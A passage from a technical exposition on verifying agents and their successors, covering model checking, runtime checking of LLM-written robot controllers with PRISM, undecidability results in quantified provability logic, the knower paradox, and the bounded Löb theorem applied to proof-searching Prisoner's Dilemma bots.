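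Symbolic model checkers use such short descriptions. They represent whole sets of states as compact diagrams, so the argument about table entries doesn't rule out a symbolic checker that examines itself. But the diagrams can grow very large, and their size depends on the order of the variables. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Even with perfect compression, a checker inside an agent can fail. Suppose the agent uses its own text to ask the checker, "Will I ever set the bit?" It then sets the bit if the answer is no and leaves it alone if the answer is yes. Either answer would be wrong, so a checker inside this agent can't always stop with a correct answer. This is the self-defeating rule again, but now the agent can run it. The checker must either be allowed to answer "unknown" or run outside the agent, where the agent can't use its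 answer to do the opposite.

### What abstraction can miss

An abstract model reduces the number of states by grouping similar ones. It links one group to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second. Every run of the real system then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if the abstract model never reaches a group containing a bad state, the real system never reaches a bad state.

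For the tank under its original rule, we can group levels 0 and 1 as "low". The five reachable states then form three groups: low with the valve open, low with it closed, and full with it closed. None of these groups leads to an overflow, so we have proved the same safety claim with a smaller model.

Grouping levels 1 and 2 instead gives a false alarm, because it puts the states (1, open) and (2, open) in the same group. The real system never enters (2, open), but it would overflow on the next step from there, so the abstract model contains a path from the starting state to an overflow.

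Grouping levels 0 and 1 can also cause a false alarm. The step from (0, open) to (1, open) becomes a link from a group to itself. The abstract model therefore allows a run in which the valve stays open forever without filling the tank, although the real tank always fills. In both cases, engineers can examine the counterexample, find that it is impossible, and split the group that caused it.

If a model leaves out real behaviour, the checker can approve an unsafe system. For example, suppose a program runs a model checker for several seconds before closing the valve that fills a tank, but its model treats the decision as instantaneous. The checker may find no overflow even though water keeps entering the real tank during the check. More computing time won't reveal this error unless someone adds the delay to the model.

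### Checking a controller before each run

Some self-adaptive systems, which change their behaviour as conditions change, run a model checker during normal operation. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) argued that critical software should verify such changes continually. *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi) also describes keeping models and model checking available while the software runs, so that it can predict the effects of a change. These methods usually calculate the probability of an event, such as a failure, rather than checking only whether it is possible.

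*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes an earlier tool, Lotus@Runtime, which updates the probabilities in a transition model as the system runs. The tool sends a notification if the updated model violates a requirement about which states the system may reach.

A more recent system checks its controller before each run. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested it on simulated robots that must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. The robot moves in its intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to the left or right of it with equal probability. It must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, visit the goals in the right order with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

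A language model writes the controllers in advance as lists of rules. Before a run on a new map, an adaptation manager does the following:

1. It builds a model of the map and uses the model checker PRISM to test the current rule list.
2. If that list fails, it tests the others in its library.
3. If none passes, it asks the language model for a new list, using PRISM's results as feedback, and checks the result again.
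4. If that also fails, it postpones the run. Where PRISM can export a suitable strategy, it can instead have PRISM compute one for that map.

PRISM calculates a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and the manager accepts a list only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. In one example, a list reached the second goal before the third with a worst-case probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8. The manager rejected it and obtained a new list for which this probability was 0.822.

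Keeping an existing list required one check, which took a median of 2.7 seconds. Generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds. On the grid maps, computing a strategy from scratch took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. The rule lists from Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of the new maps, most of which were larger than any map used to write the lists. In three sequences totalling 36 runs, one library supplied an approved list for 31 runs without generating new lists, and for 34 when the manager could ask for them.

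The method was less successful on a version of Pac-Man in which the probability of a ghost catching the player had to be at most 0.56. For games of length 100, PRISM couldn't build the full model. It could check the smaller model left after a rule list excluded many moves, which had 14.1 million states. But no controller met the requirement on games longer than 20. The requirement was demanding, since at length 50 even the best possible strategy would beat the limit by only 0.009.

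These checks avoid both kinds of self-reference discussed above. The rules depend on features such as the obstacle's position, not on what the controller knows about its future choices. The model contains the controller and its environment, but not the manager, the language model or PRISM. A positive result therefore covers the next run with a fixed controller, not the manager's future decisions. The robot also waits for the check to finish before it starts moving, so the checking time can't cause a collision.

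The guarantee still depends on the model's probabilities. If the floor is wet and moves succeed only 60% of the time, a controller that passed the check may fail its requirements. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes methods that measure how sensitive a result is to unknown parameters, and others that treat the environment as an opponent in a game. These can show whether a controller would still meet its requirements on a slippery floor, if the model includes that possibility.

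## What fails when quantifiers are added

Before the valve program hands over control, it wants to know that every act its successor takes, in every situation, is safe. In symbols this is

∀b ∀s (does(b, s) → safe(b, s)),

where b ranges over acts, s over situations, and ∀ means "for every". (Earlier sections treated the situation as part of the act. Here it gets its own variable.) Propositional logic can only list the instances of such a claim, and the list may have no end. First-order logic, which adds ∀ and ∃ ("there is"), makes the claim easy to write, but it takes away most of the guarantees that made GL so convenient.

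### A proof for each act, or one proof for all

When a formula contains both quantifiers and boxes, their order matters. ∀x □safe(x) means that each act has its own proof of safety, while □∀x safe(x) means that a single proof covers them all. PA proves that the second implies the first, because adding a line to the general proof gives a proof of any instance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Barcan formula fails for provability. PA can prove every instance of a statement without proving the general statement. Suppose that at step n a successor checks whether n codes a proof of ⊥ in PA, and floods the plant if it does. For each n, PA proves by calculation that step n is safe. But a proof that every step is safe would prove PA consistent, so PA has no such proof. An overseer who checked the steps one at a time would never find a problem, but could never finish because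 there are infinitely many steps.

The program therefore needs the single proof. One possible source is a quantified version of its trust premise, ∀x(□safe(x) → safe(x)). Suppose T proves this. Since □∀x safe(x) implies ∀x □safe(x), T also proves □∀x safe(x) → ∀x safe(x). By Löb's theorem, T then proves ∀x safe(x), which means it proves that every act is safe, including filling a full tank.

### Plain first-order logic

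Some of the failures come from the quantifiers alone, without any boxes. A first-order formula is valid if it is true in every structure, whatever its letters stand for. Every valid formula has a proof, so an exhaustive search eventually finds one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 and 1937 that no program can correctly classify every formula as valid or invalid.

Searching for a finite countermodel works in GL because every invalid formula has one, but some invalid first-order formulas are false only in infinite structures. For example, three statements are all true of the natural numbers but cannot all be true in a finite structure: every situation has a later one, "later than" is transitive, and no situation is later than itself. The negation of their conjunction is therefore invalid, but a search for a finite countermodel will never end.

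A machine can quickly check the proof that the limiter keeps every tank below the brim, even though the proof covers infinitely many steps. Undecidability doesn't make such proofs rarer, so it matters less than it may seem to. But when the program's claim doesn't follow from its axioms, undecidability means the program may never determine that.

### Vardanyan's theorem

Quantified provability logic adds □ to first-order logic without function symbols. A realization now assigns each predicate letter a formula of arithmetic, and the quantifiers range over the natural numbers. If x stands for the number n, □safe(x) means that PA proves the formula assigned to safe with the numeral for n in place of x. A formula is valid if PA proves all its realizations.

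Solovay's theorem shows that GL's axioms are complete for the propositional case. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no computable set of axioms is complete once quantifiers are added, because the valid formulas form a Π⁰₂-complete set. Adding GL's axioms to first-order logic therefore leaves some valid formulas unprovable.

The question "Does this program halt on input 7?" is semi-decidable, because if the answer is yes, running the program will eventually confirm it. "Does it halt on every input?" is a Π⁰₂ question, which means it has the form "for every x, is there a y such that...", where the rest is a check that always ends. Running the program can't confirm that it halts on every input, because there are infinitely many, and can't refute it either, because a run that hasn't stopped might stop later.

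Validity in quantified provability logic also has this form, because a formula is valid if, for every realization of it, there is a proof in PA. "Complete" means that a program can translate every other Π⁰₂ question into a question about whether some formula is valid. So no program can list all the valid formulas, and none can list all the invalid ones. Even a halting oracle, which could decide first-order validity, couldn't decide validity in quantified provability logic.

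The proof builds on an idea of Sergei Artemov's, which is to make modal formulas describe arithmetic itself. Take predicate letters for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and equality, and let F be any sentence of arithmetic written with them. Then construct a formula "if the premises hold, then F", with these premises:

1. The letters satisfy a suitable finite list of axioms for arithmetic.
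2. PA can settle every particular fact about each letter. For addition, this means ∀x∀y∀z(Sum(x,y,z) → □Sum(x,y,z)), and the same with ¬Sum in place of Sum.

If a realization makes the premises true, a program can decide whether Sum holds of three given numbers by searching for a proof and a refutation in PA side by side. Premise 2 guarantees that it finds one, and PA proves only truths, so the answer is correct. The letters therefore describe a structure that a program can compute. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that the only computable structure satisfying PA is the ordinary natural numbers, up to a renaming of the elements. As *Tennenbaum's Theorem* explains, some finitely axiomatised parts of PA are enough for this result, so premise 1 can be a finite list.

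The premises thus characterize the natural numbers, and the whole formula is true under every realization exactly when F is true. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of modal formulas that are true under every realization. If PA must prove every realization, the corresponding set is Π⁰₂, and Vardanyan refined the encoding to show that it is Π⁰₂-complete.

Restricting the vocabulary doesn't help much. *An Escape from Vardanyan’s Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2023) notes that the result already holds with one unary predicate letter (a letter for a property of single objects, such as "is safe"), even if no box occurs inside another. Changing the theory doesn't help either. *Vardanyan’s theorem for extensions of IΣ1* (de Jonge, 2005) extends the result to theories with far less induction than PA, provided they don't prove their own inconsistency. In a theory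 that does, such as PA with □⊥ added, the box is trivial because every boxed formula is a theorem.

### Fixed points and models

Adding GL's axioms to first-order logic gives the system QGL. Its proofs translate into proofs in PA, so a QGL prover never accepts a principle that is invalid for PA. But Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that QGL cannot prove some principles that are valid for PA, and by Vardanyan's theorem no mechanically recognisable list of extra axioms would supply them all.

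Montagna also found that QGL lacks the fixed-point property. The diagonal lemma still produces self-referential sentences, but we can't always replace them with equivalent formulas that don't refer to themselves. This matters for programs like FairBot, whose moves we computed rank by rank. That method stops because a match involves finitely many boxed formulas, each of which can change value only once. But a formula such as □P(x) has a separate value for each object x. If there are infinitely many objects, some of these values may change at every rank, so the computation may never settle.

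His third result is that some formulas hold in every model whose links obey QGL's axioms, yet QGL doesn't prove them. Defining the logic by those models instead of by axioms would make mechanical checking even harder. *Predicate counterparts of modal logics of provability* (Rybakov, 2024) shows that the set of formulas valid in those models is Π¹₁-hard, even with two or three variables and one or two unary letters. Π¹₁ questions can begin with "for every set of numbers", and they include problems far harder than anything in Π⁰₂.

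### Knowledge as a property of sentences

An agent may also need to quantify over sentences. With a knowledge operator, the valve program can express "the successor knows that tank 3 is full" but not "everything the successor knows is true", because its variables stand for tanks and acts, not sentences. The obvious fix is to treat knowledge like provability, with a predicate K(x) that is true of the code number of each sentence the agent knows.

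Richard Montague showed in 1963 that such a predicate leads to a contradiction, given two principles that most people would accept for knowledge:

- **Truth.** K⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every sentence φ.
- **Necessitation.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ K⌜φ⌝.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent doesn't know D". T then proves each of these lines.

1. D ↔ ¬K⌜D⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
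2. K⌜D⌝ → D, by truth.
3. K⌜D⌝ → ¬K⌜D⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K⌜D⌝, from line 3.
5. D, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K⌜D⌝, by necessitation from line 5.
7. ⊥, from lines 4 and 6.

An earlier section derived a similar contradiction from Löb's theorem, but that argument also needed D2 and D3. Montague's argument doesn't assume that the agent draws conclusions from what it knows, or that it knows what it knows. Provability in PA avoids the contradiction because PA doesn't prove line 2.

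David Kaplan and Montague published a related argument, the knower paradox, in 1960. It replaces necessitation with a weaker assumption. Let N be a sentence with T ⊢ N ↔ K⌜¬N⌝, and let E be the instance of truth K⌜¬N⌝ → ¬N. Given E, N implies its own negation, so T proves E → ¬N. Suppose the agent knows E and knows whatever T proves to follow from what it knows. Then it knows ¬N, so N is true. But E is also true, so N is false.

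Propositional logics of knowledge such as S5 contain both of Montague's principles and are consistent. Both principles hold in the model from the discussion of Payor's lemma, whose single world links to itself. We can write p ↔ ¬Kp in these logics, and it can be true in a particular situation. For example, if tank 3 is full and the agent hasn't read the gauge, then "tank 3 is full" is true and unknown. But necessitation applies only to theorems, and no formula p makes p ↔ ¬Kp a theorem of S5. The diagonal lemma makes line 1 a theorem, which allows the step to line 6.

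Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed a repair in 1986. Every formula of modal logic can be translated into the language with K(x), and they restricted the principles of knowledge to these translations. The restricted principles are consistent, because D isn't the translation of any modal formula. The agent can now state "everything the successor knows is true", which was the reason for introducing the predicate, but the principles don't apply to this sentence because it isn't a translation either.

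Thomas Bolander's work in the 2000s on introspective agents uses graphs to study which kinds of self-reference cause trouble. In these graphs, each sentence has an arrow to every sentence it describes as known or unknown, so D has an arrow to itself. The principles are safe for a sentence if every path of arrows from it ends. This allows long chains of knowledge about knowledge, but a sentence about everything the agent knows is still excluded because it has an arrow to every sentence, including itself.

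*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* weakens the axioms rather than restricting self-reference, since people can reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents presumably will too. It adds that common knowledge, a standard notion in game theory, is itself defined self-referentially: φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. The paper keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and treats introspection, the principle that an agent knows what it knows, as what separates the dangerous logics from the safe ones.

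That diagnosis seems incomplete, because Montague's derivation doesn't use introspection. Any logic that admits D and keeps both truth and necessitation is inconsistent. Anyone who wants to keep D and truth has to limit necessitation, and so accept an agent that doesn't know some theorems of its own theory.

### Higher-order logic

Higher-order logic also lets variables range over properties, so the valve program could use the statement "whatever property the successor tests for, it tests correctly". In the standard semantics, "every property" means every set of objects, including sets that no formula describes.

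Quantifying over properties makes the logic expressive enough to state induction as a single axiom. A finite list of axioms then describes the natural numbers exactly, ruling out the extra "numbers" of earlier sections. If N is the conjunction of those axioms, a sentence F of arithmetic is true exactly when N → F is valid.

The same fact rules out a complete proof system. If every valid formula had a checkable proof, a program could search for proofs of N → F and N → ¬F at once, and would eventually find one. The truths of arithmetic would then be decidable, but we saw in the first section that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic is decidable. Henkin's semantics instead lets property variables range over a smaller collection of sets. It has a complete proof system, but it again allows the structures with extra numbers.

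Many proof assistants use higher-order logic anyway. Their rules are sound, so whatever they prove is valid, and the truths they cannot prove seldom matter in ordinary verification.

### Keeping the quantifiers and dropping negation

Artemov's encoding uses negation and implication to state its premises. *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (De Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2020) presents a system, QRC₁, that leaves out both. Its formulas use only predicate letters, ⊤ for truth, "and", ∀ and ◇, so they also lack "or" and "there is". Its theorems are statements A ⊢ B, "B follows from A", where A and B are formulas of this kind.

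Here P(x) stands for a set of axioms that may vary with x, such as the axioms successor x reasons with. Both "and" and ∀ pool axioms, so ∀x P(x) is the combined theory of all the successors. ◇A means the theory A is consistent.

The propositional rules include ◇◇A ⊢ ◇A (D3 in another form) and a rule that derives ◇A ⊢ ◇B from A ⊢ B. With the rules for ∀, a short derivation shows that if the successors' combined theory is consistent, then each successor's theory is consistent.

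1. P(x) ⊢ P(x).
2. ∀x P(x) ⊢ P(x), since the combined theory includes each part.
3. ◇∀x P(x) ⊢ ◇P(x), by the rule for ◇.
4. ◇∀x P(x) ⊢ ∀x ◇P(x), since x was arbitrary.

QRC₁ doesn't prove the converse, and it shouldn't, because one successor might use PA with Con and another PA with □⊥. Each theory is consistent, but together they contradict each other.

QRC₁ is decidable because every statement it doesn't prove has a finite countermodel. In 2020, de Almeida Borges and Joosten conjectured that it proves every principle of this form that holds for PA, and they later proved the conjecture. *Towards a Coq formalization of a quantified modal logic* (2022) presents a version of the system in the proof assistant Coq.

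*Modular proof analysis and cut elimination for the Reflection Calculi* (Perini Brogi and Joosten, 2026) gives an equivalent set of rules that makes the system easier to search. The original rules let a prover get from A to B through any intermediate formula C, so a program working backward from A ⊢ B would have to guess C. The new rules avoid this guess. In the propositional part, each backward step leads to a part of A paired with a part of B. If each formula has 20 parts, there are at most 400 such pairs, and a program can work through them in polynomial time. With quantifiers, the program must also choose which term to substitute for a variable, so the search branches more.

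QRC₁ seriously limits an agent that wants to reason about acts. It can't express "If the successor does b, then b is safe" as a formula, because the sentence contains an implication under a quantifier. The system suits questions about which theories are consistent with one another.

### How close the undecidable fragments lie

Other restrictions keep negation but limit the predicate letters or the number of variables. *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) describes which of these limits make first-order logic without boxes decidable. Formulas with only unary letters are decidable, but a single binary letter, for a relation such as "later than", is enough for undecidability. Formulas with two variables are also decidable, but not those with three. Even the usual statement that "later than" is transitive uses three.

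Adding modal operators makes much smaller fragments of first-order logic undecidable. Kripke showed in 1962 that two unary predicate letters, P and Q, are enough to make a wide range of quantified modal logics undecidable. His proof uses the formula ◇(P(x) ∧ Q(y)). In a suitable model, P and Q are each true of exactly one object at each world, so the formula can represent any binary relation between x and y.

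Rybakov and Shkatov got the same result for QGL with two variables and one unary letter. They start from a known undecidable problem, whether a given set of square tiles can cover an infinite grid. Earlier work had turned this problem into modal formulas with two variables and many unary letters. To replace those letters with a single letter P, they attach chains of worlds to the model, along which P(x) alternates between true and false. The number of alternations in a chain determines which original letter it replaces.

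This fragment becomes decidable again if each box applies only to a formula with at most one free variable. This restriction rules out Kripke's trick, since ◇(P(x) ∧ Q(y)) has two free variables. Replacing □ with temporal operators does not avoid the problem, since *Undecidability of QLTL and QCTL with two variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2021) proves the corresponding undecidability result for quantified temporal logic.

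These results are about QGL and temporal logic. For the principles that hold in PA itself, *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* records that the case of formulas with only one variable is decidable. This case includes the quantified trust premise and the claim that the successor has a proof for everything it does, ∀x(does(x) → □safe(x)).

### Grounding

Engineers who need an answer often fix a finite list of objects and replace each quantifier with a list of instances, which is called grounding. With 10 acts and 6 steps, "every act at every step is safe" becomes a conjunction of 10 × 6 = 60 implications. A claim about how two acts at different times might interfere covers 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs.

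The count depends on what a situation includes. If an act's safety depends on everything the successor did before it, we have to consider every sequence of acts. There are 10 + 10² + ... + 10⁶ = 1,111,110 sequences of up to six acts. Doubling the steps to 12 raises the 60 instances to 120, but the number of sequences to more than a trillion. A solver can avoid listing the sequences by using one letter for each act at each step and searching for a combination that violates the claim, but this still takes exponential time in the worst case.

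Grounding also works for formulas with boxes. A box over a finite conjunction is equivalent to the conjunction of the boxes, so if each act has a proof, one proof covers all the acts. The propositional procedure for GL can then decide the grounded formula. But the program needs an axiom stating that its list of acts is complete, and the result doesn't apply to a successor that uses an unlisted act or runs for more steps than the grounding covers.

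For some claims, a finite check covers every possible domain. Suppose the axioms contain only statements about all objects, with no claims that some further object exists, and use no function symbols. If "every act in every situation is safe" doesn't follow from them, there is a structure with an unsafe act b in some situation s. We can remove every object except b, s and the objects the axioms name, and the smaller structure is still a counterexample, because statements about all objects remain true when objects are removed. With five named objects, the program needs to check only structures with at most seven objects. Rybakov and Shkatov, in *Undecidability with an unary predicate and two variables*, list this class as ∃\*∀\*, after the order of its quantifiers. Adding the axiom "every situation has a next one" takes the problem outside the class, because removing objects could make that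 axiom false.

In the table, NEXPTIME-complete means that a countermodel may take exponentially long to write down and every known method takes at least exponential time on the hardest formulas. With unary letters or two variables, a countermodel may need exponentially many objects. In the class ∃\*∀\*, a countermodel needs few objects, but a letter for a relation with many arguments can need an exponentially large table of values.

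| Fragment | Decidable? | Cost | A claim it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional GL | Yes | PSPACE-complete | If this act is provably safe, then it is provable that it is provably safe |
| QRC₁ | Yes | Polynomial without quantifiers; with them, the search branches over terms | If the successors' combined theory is consistent, each one's is |
| Provability in PA, one variable | Yes | At least that of GL | The successor has a proof of safety for everything it does |
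| Provability in PA, any number of variables | No, and no program can list the valid formulas | No complete search exists | For every act, some later act provably reverses it |
| First-order, unary letters only | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete | Every act that the limiter permits is safe |
| First-order, two variables | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete | Every act has another act that reverses it |
| First-order, ∃\*∀\* | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete | Given rules about all acts and situations, no act is ever unsafe |
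| Full first-order logic | Only semi-decidable | No computable limit on the length of the search | Every situation has a later one in which all tanks are below the brim |
| Higher-order, standard semantics | No, and no program can list the valid formulas | No complete search exists | Whatever property the successor tests for, it tests correctly |
| Grounded first-order, 10 acts over 6 steps | Yes | 60 instances, or 1,111,110 sequences if history matters; exponential time in the worst case | None of these 10 acts is unsafe in the next 6 steps |

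## Proof search with a limited budget

Without a halting oracle, a program like FairBot has to stop searching at some point and act on what it has found. If we limit the length of the proofs it looks for, every search finishes. But the program's behavior then depends on how long the shortest proofs are, which is usually harder to work out than whether proofs exist.

### Counting symbols

Let □_k φ be the sentence "φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols". In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch counts symbols rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store. He also assumes that T uses binary notation for numbers, so writing k takes only about log₂ k symbols (20 for a million, 40 for a trillion).

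Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so a program can check them all and stop. □_k φ is therefore decidable, but the check is hardly practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ texts of exactly 100 symbols. The same check can be formalized as a calculation in T, so T proves □_k φ if the sentence is true and refutes it if it is false. Without the limit, T may be unable to refute □φ when φ has no proof.

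Four statements about a search are easy to confuse.

| Statement | What it means |
|---|---|
| The search for φ fails | No text of at most k symbols is a proof of φ |
| T refutes φ within the budget | Some text of at most k symbols is a proof of ¬φ |
| T proves that the search fails | Some text, of any length, is a proof of ¬□_k φ |
| T proves within the budget that the search fails | Some text of at most k symbols is a proof of ¬□_k φ |

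Suppose the shortest proof of φ in T has a million symbols and the budget is 1,000. The search fails, although φ is a theorem. If T is consistent, it doesn't refute φ, but it does prove that the search fails. One such proof checks every text of at most 1,000 symbols and shows that none of them is a proof of φ. It is much less clear whether any proof that the search fails fits within 1,000 symbols.

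If the valve program's successor accepts only proofs of at most k symbols, the trust premise becomes □_k safe(b) → safe(b). T proves this for each particular k and b. If safe(b) has a proof within the limit, T proves safe(b). Otherwise, T proves ¬□_k safe(b) by checking every candidate proof of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem still rules out a single proof for all k when safe(b) is unprovable, because "for every k, □_k safe(b) → safe(b)" is equivalent to the original premise. For a fixed k, the obstacle is the length of T's proof, discussed below.

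### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch's theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f(k) that sets the budget for each k.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** If T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)) and f grows fast enough, then T ⊢ ∀k > K p(k) for some threshold K.

The theorem requires T to represent every computable function, write numbers compactly and allow abbreviations inside proofs. It also requires a version of D3 that bounds proof length. If φ has a proof of at most m symbols, T must be able to prove that fact in at most E(m) symbols, and T must also prove this implication: T ⊢ □_m φ → □_E(m) □_m φ. "Fast enough" then means that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k).

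The proof follows Löb's original argument while keeping track of lengths. Take the simple case where f(k) = k and E(m) is a fixed multiple of m, and let m be √k, rounded down. A version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula ψ such that T proves, for all k at once,

ψ(k) ↔ (□_m ψ(k) → p(k)).

T can then reason as follows for every sufficiently large k.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols.
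2. Specialising the equivalence to this k costs a multiple of log k symbols. Together with the proof of ψ(k), it gives a proof of □_m ψ(k) → p(k).
3. The sentence □_m ψ(k) itself has a proof of at most E(m) symbols.
4. Combining these gives a proof of p(k). Its length is m + E(m) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large. So □_k p(k) holds.
5. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) follows.
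6. We have derived p(k) from □_m ψ(k), and that implication is equivalent to ψ(k). So T proves ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of fixed length.
7. Specialising that proof to a particular k again adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k the total is below √k, so □_m ψ(k) holds, and therefore so does p(k).

The argument works because the budget grows in proportion to k, while the length of the required proofs grows much more slowly. Doubling k doubles the budget but adds only one binary digit to k.

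Critch expects E to be roughly linear for real theorem provers, but he argues for this from the resources needed to encode and check proofs and doesn't prove it for a particular system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a weaker bound for a system they specify completely. Their E is a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem, and the bound doesn't require abbreviations.

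With a bound that large, m = √k no longer works, because m¹⁶ is k⁸. A smaller choice such as m = (log₂ k)² works, but then k exceeds m¹⁶ only when k is above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This figure comes from an upper bound and ignores constant factors, so the real threshold may be far lower. Still, it shows that an engineer can learn very little from "for sufficiently large k" about which budget to choose.

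### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, studies two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- **DupocBot(k)** ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
- **CupodBot(k)** ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

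DupocBot(k) is a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p(k) has such a proof, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so T can prove □_k p(k) → p(k) from the code. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

The proof that the two copies cooperate doesn't have to trace either search step by step. It uses a general fact about the code, that a short enough proof of cooperation would cause cooperation, and that fact takes no longer to prove when the search is long. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The usual argument for defection mistakenly assumes that each copy has to prove that the other finds a proof, which requires proving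 that the other proves that the first finds a proof, and so on until the budget runs out.

Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. The argument is the same, with p(k) as "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". CupodBot cooperates by default and DupocBot defects by default, but two copies of either bot find the proof they are searching for and do the opposite of their default.

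The two programs can have different code, as with FairBot, and different budgets. A proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent's code, so Critch gives each program an extra allowance that grows with the length of that code. If the allowance grows fast enough and both budgets are large enough, any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates will cooperate with each other. If E is linear, an allowance slightly above 6ℓ² is enough for an opponent with ℓ symbols of code. For 1,000 symbols of code, that is about six million symbols.

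### When a search fails

Löb's theorem deals with searches that succeed. Other matches depend on one program proving that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving this can require a larger budget than the search itself has.

AntiBot(k) looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against its copy". If φ had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot(k) would find it and cooperate, so φ would be false. A sound theory proves no false sentences, so no such proof exists. AntiBot(k) therefore defects, and φ is true.

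Some failed searches with budget k have no certificate of at most k symbols, where a certificate is a proof of what the program does as a result of the failure. AntiBot's search is an example, because its certificate would be a proof of φ within k symbols, and we have just seen that there is none.

AntiBot's sentence, φ, does have a proof in T, but only one longer than k symbols. The proof checks every text of at most k symbols, shows that none of them proves φ, and concludes that AntiBot defects. Because T proves φ ↔ ¬□_k φ, φ is in effect Gödel's sentence with a limit on proof length. Gödel's sentence itself has no proof in T of any length.

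### Proving that there is no short contradiction

Let Con(n) be ¬□_n ⊥, "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". If T is consistent, Con(n) is true for every n, and T proves each one by a finite check. In 1979, Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and asked whether a number of symbols polynomial in n is enough. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that a polynomial number is enough for many theories, including PA.

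Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the lower bound comes from a sentence δ(n) meaning "I have no proof of at most n symbols", the same kind of sentence as AntiBot's. Any proof of δ(n) is longer than n symbols, but δ(n) follows from Con(N) for a somewhat larger N. If δ(n) had a proof of at most n symbols, T could prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts δ(n). If deriving this contradiction takes at most N = nᵈ symbols, the shortest proof of Con(N) must have about n = N^(1/d) symbols or more.

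T can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in ⊥ by listing every text of that length, which gives an exponential upper bound on the length of proof needed. A shorter proof uses a definition of truth. By Tarski's theorem, no formula can define truth for all sentences, but T can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains no sentence longer than n. T can therefore show that the axioms used in such a proof are true and that each rule preserves truth. Every line of the proof is then true, so it can't end in ⊥, which is false.

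The known bounds depend on the theory and on the rules of proof. In the table, a sequential theory is one that can code finite sequences of the objects it describes. The witness rule lets a proof go from "some x has property A" to "c has property A", where c is a new name, so the proof doesn't have to repeat a long description of x.

| Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) | Theories | Rules of proof |
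|---|---|---|
| At least n^ε | Every consistent theory with basic arithmetic and axioms that a program can recognise quickly | Standard |
| At least a constant times n/log² n | The same kind | With the witness rule |
| At most polynomial in n | Finitely axiomatised sequential theories, PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | Standard |
| At most linear in n | Finitely axiomatised sequential theories | With the witness rule |

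The lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out. If T proved Con, substituting n into that proof would give a proof of Con(n) with only about log n symbols. For large n this is shorter than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound.

These bounds determine how large a budget the valve program can approve for a successor. Suppose the successor accepts proofs of up to n symbols. To show that the successor will never find a proof that filling a full tank is safe, the program must prove roughly Con(n). If the shortest proof of this had n² symbols, a program with a budget of 10¹² could rule this out for a successor with a budget of 10⁶. That successor could do the same for one with a budget of 1,000, and the next for one with a budget of 31. If the shortest proof had fewer than n symbols,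 the budgets wouldn't have to shrink. The bounds for PA allow either case.

A successor that reasons in a stronger theory is probably harder to approve. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con is free of contradictions up to n symbols. Proving this for theories in general would also prove P ≠ NP, so nobody expects a proof soon. But greater strength alone doesn't necessarily make the proofs longer than polynomial. Pudlák reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš that T can be extended with certain true but unprovable sentences while these proofs stay polynomial.

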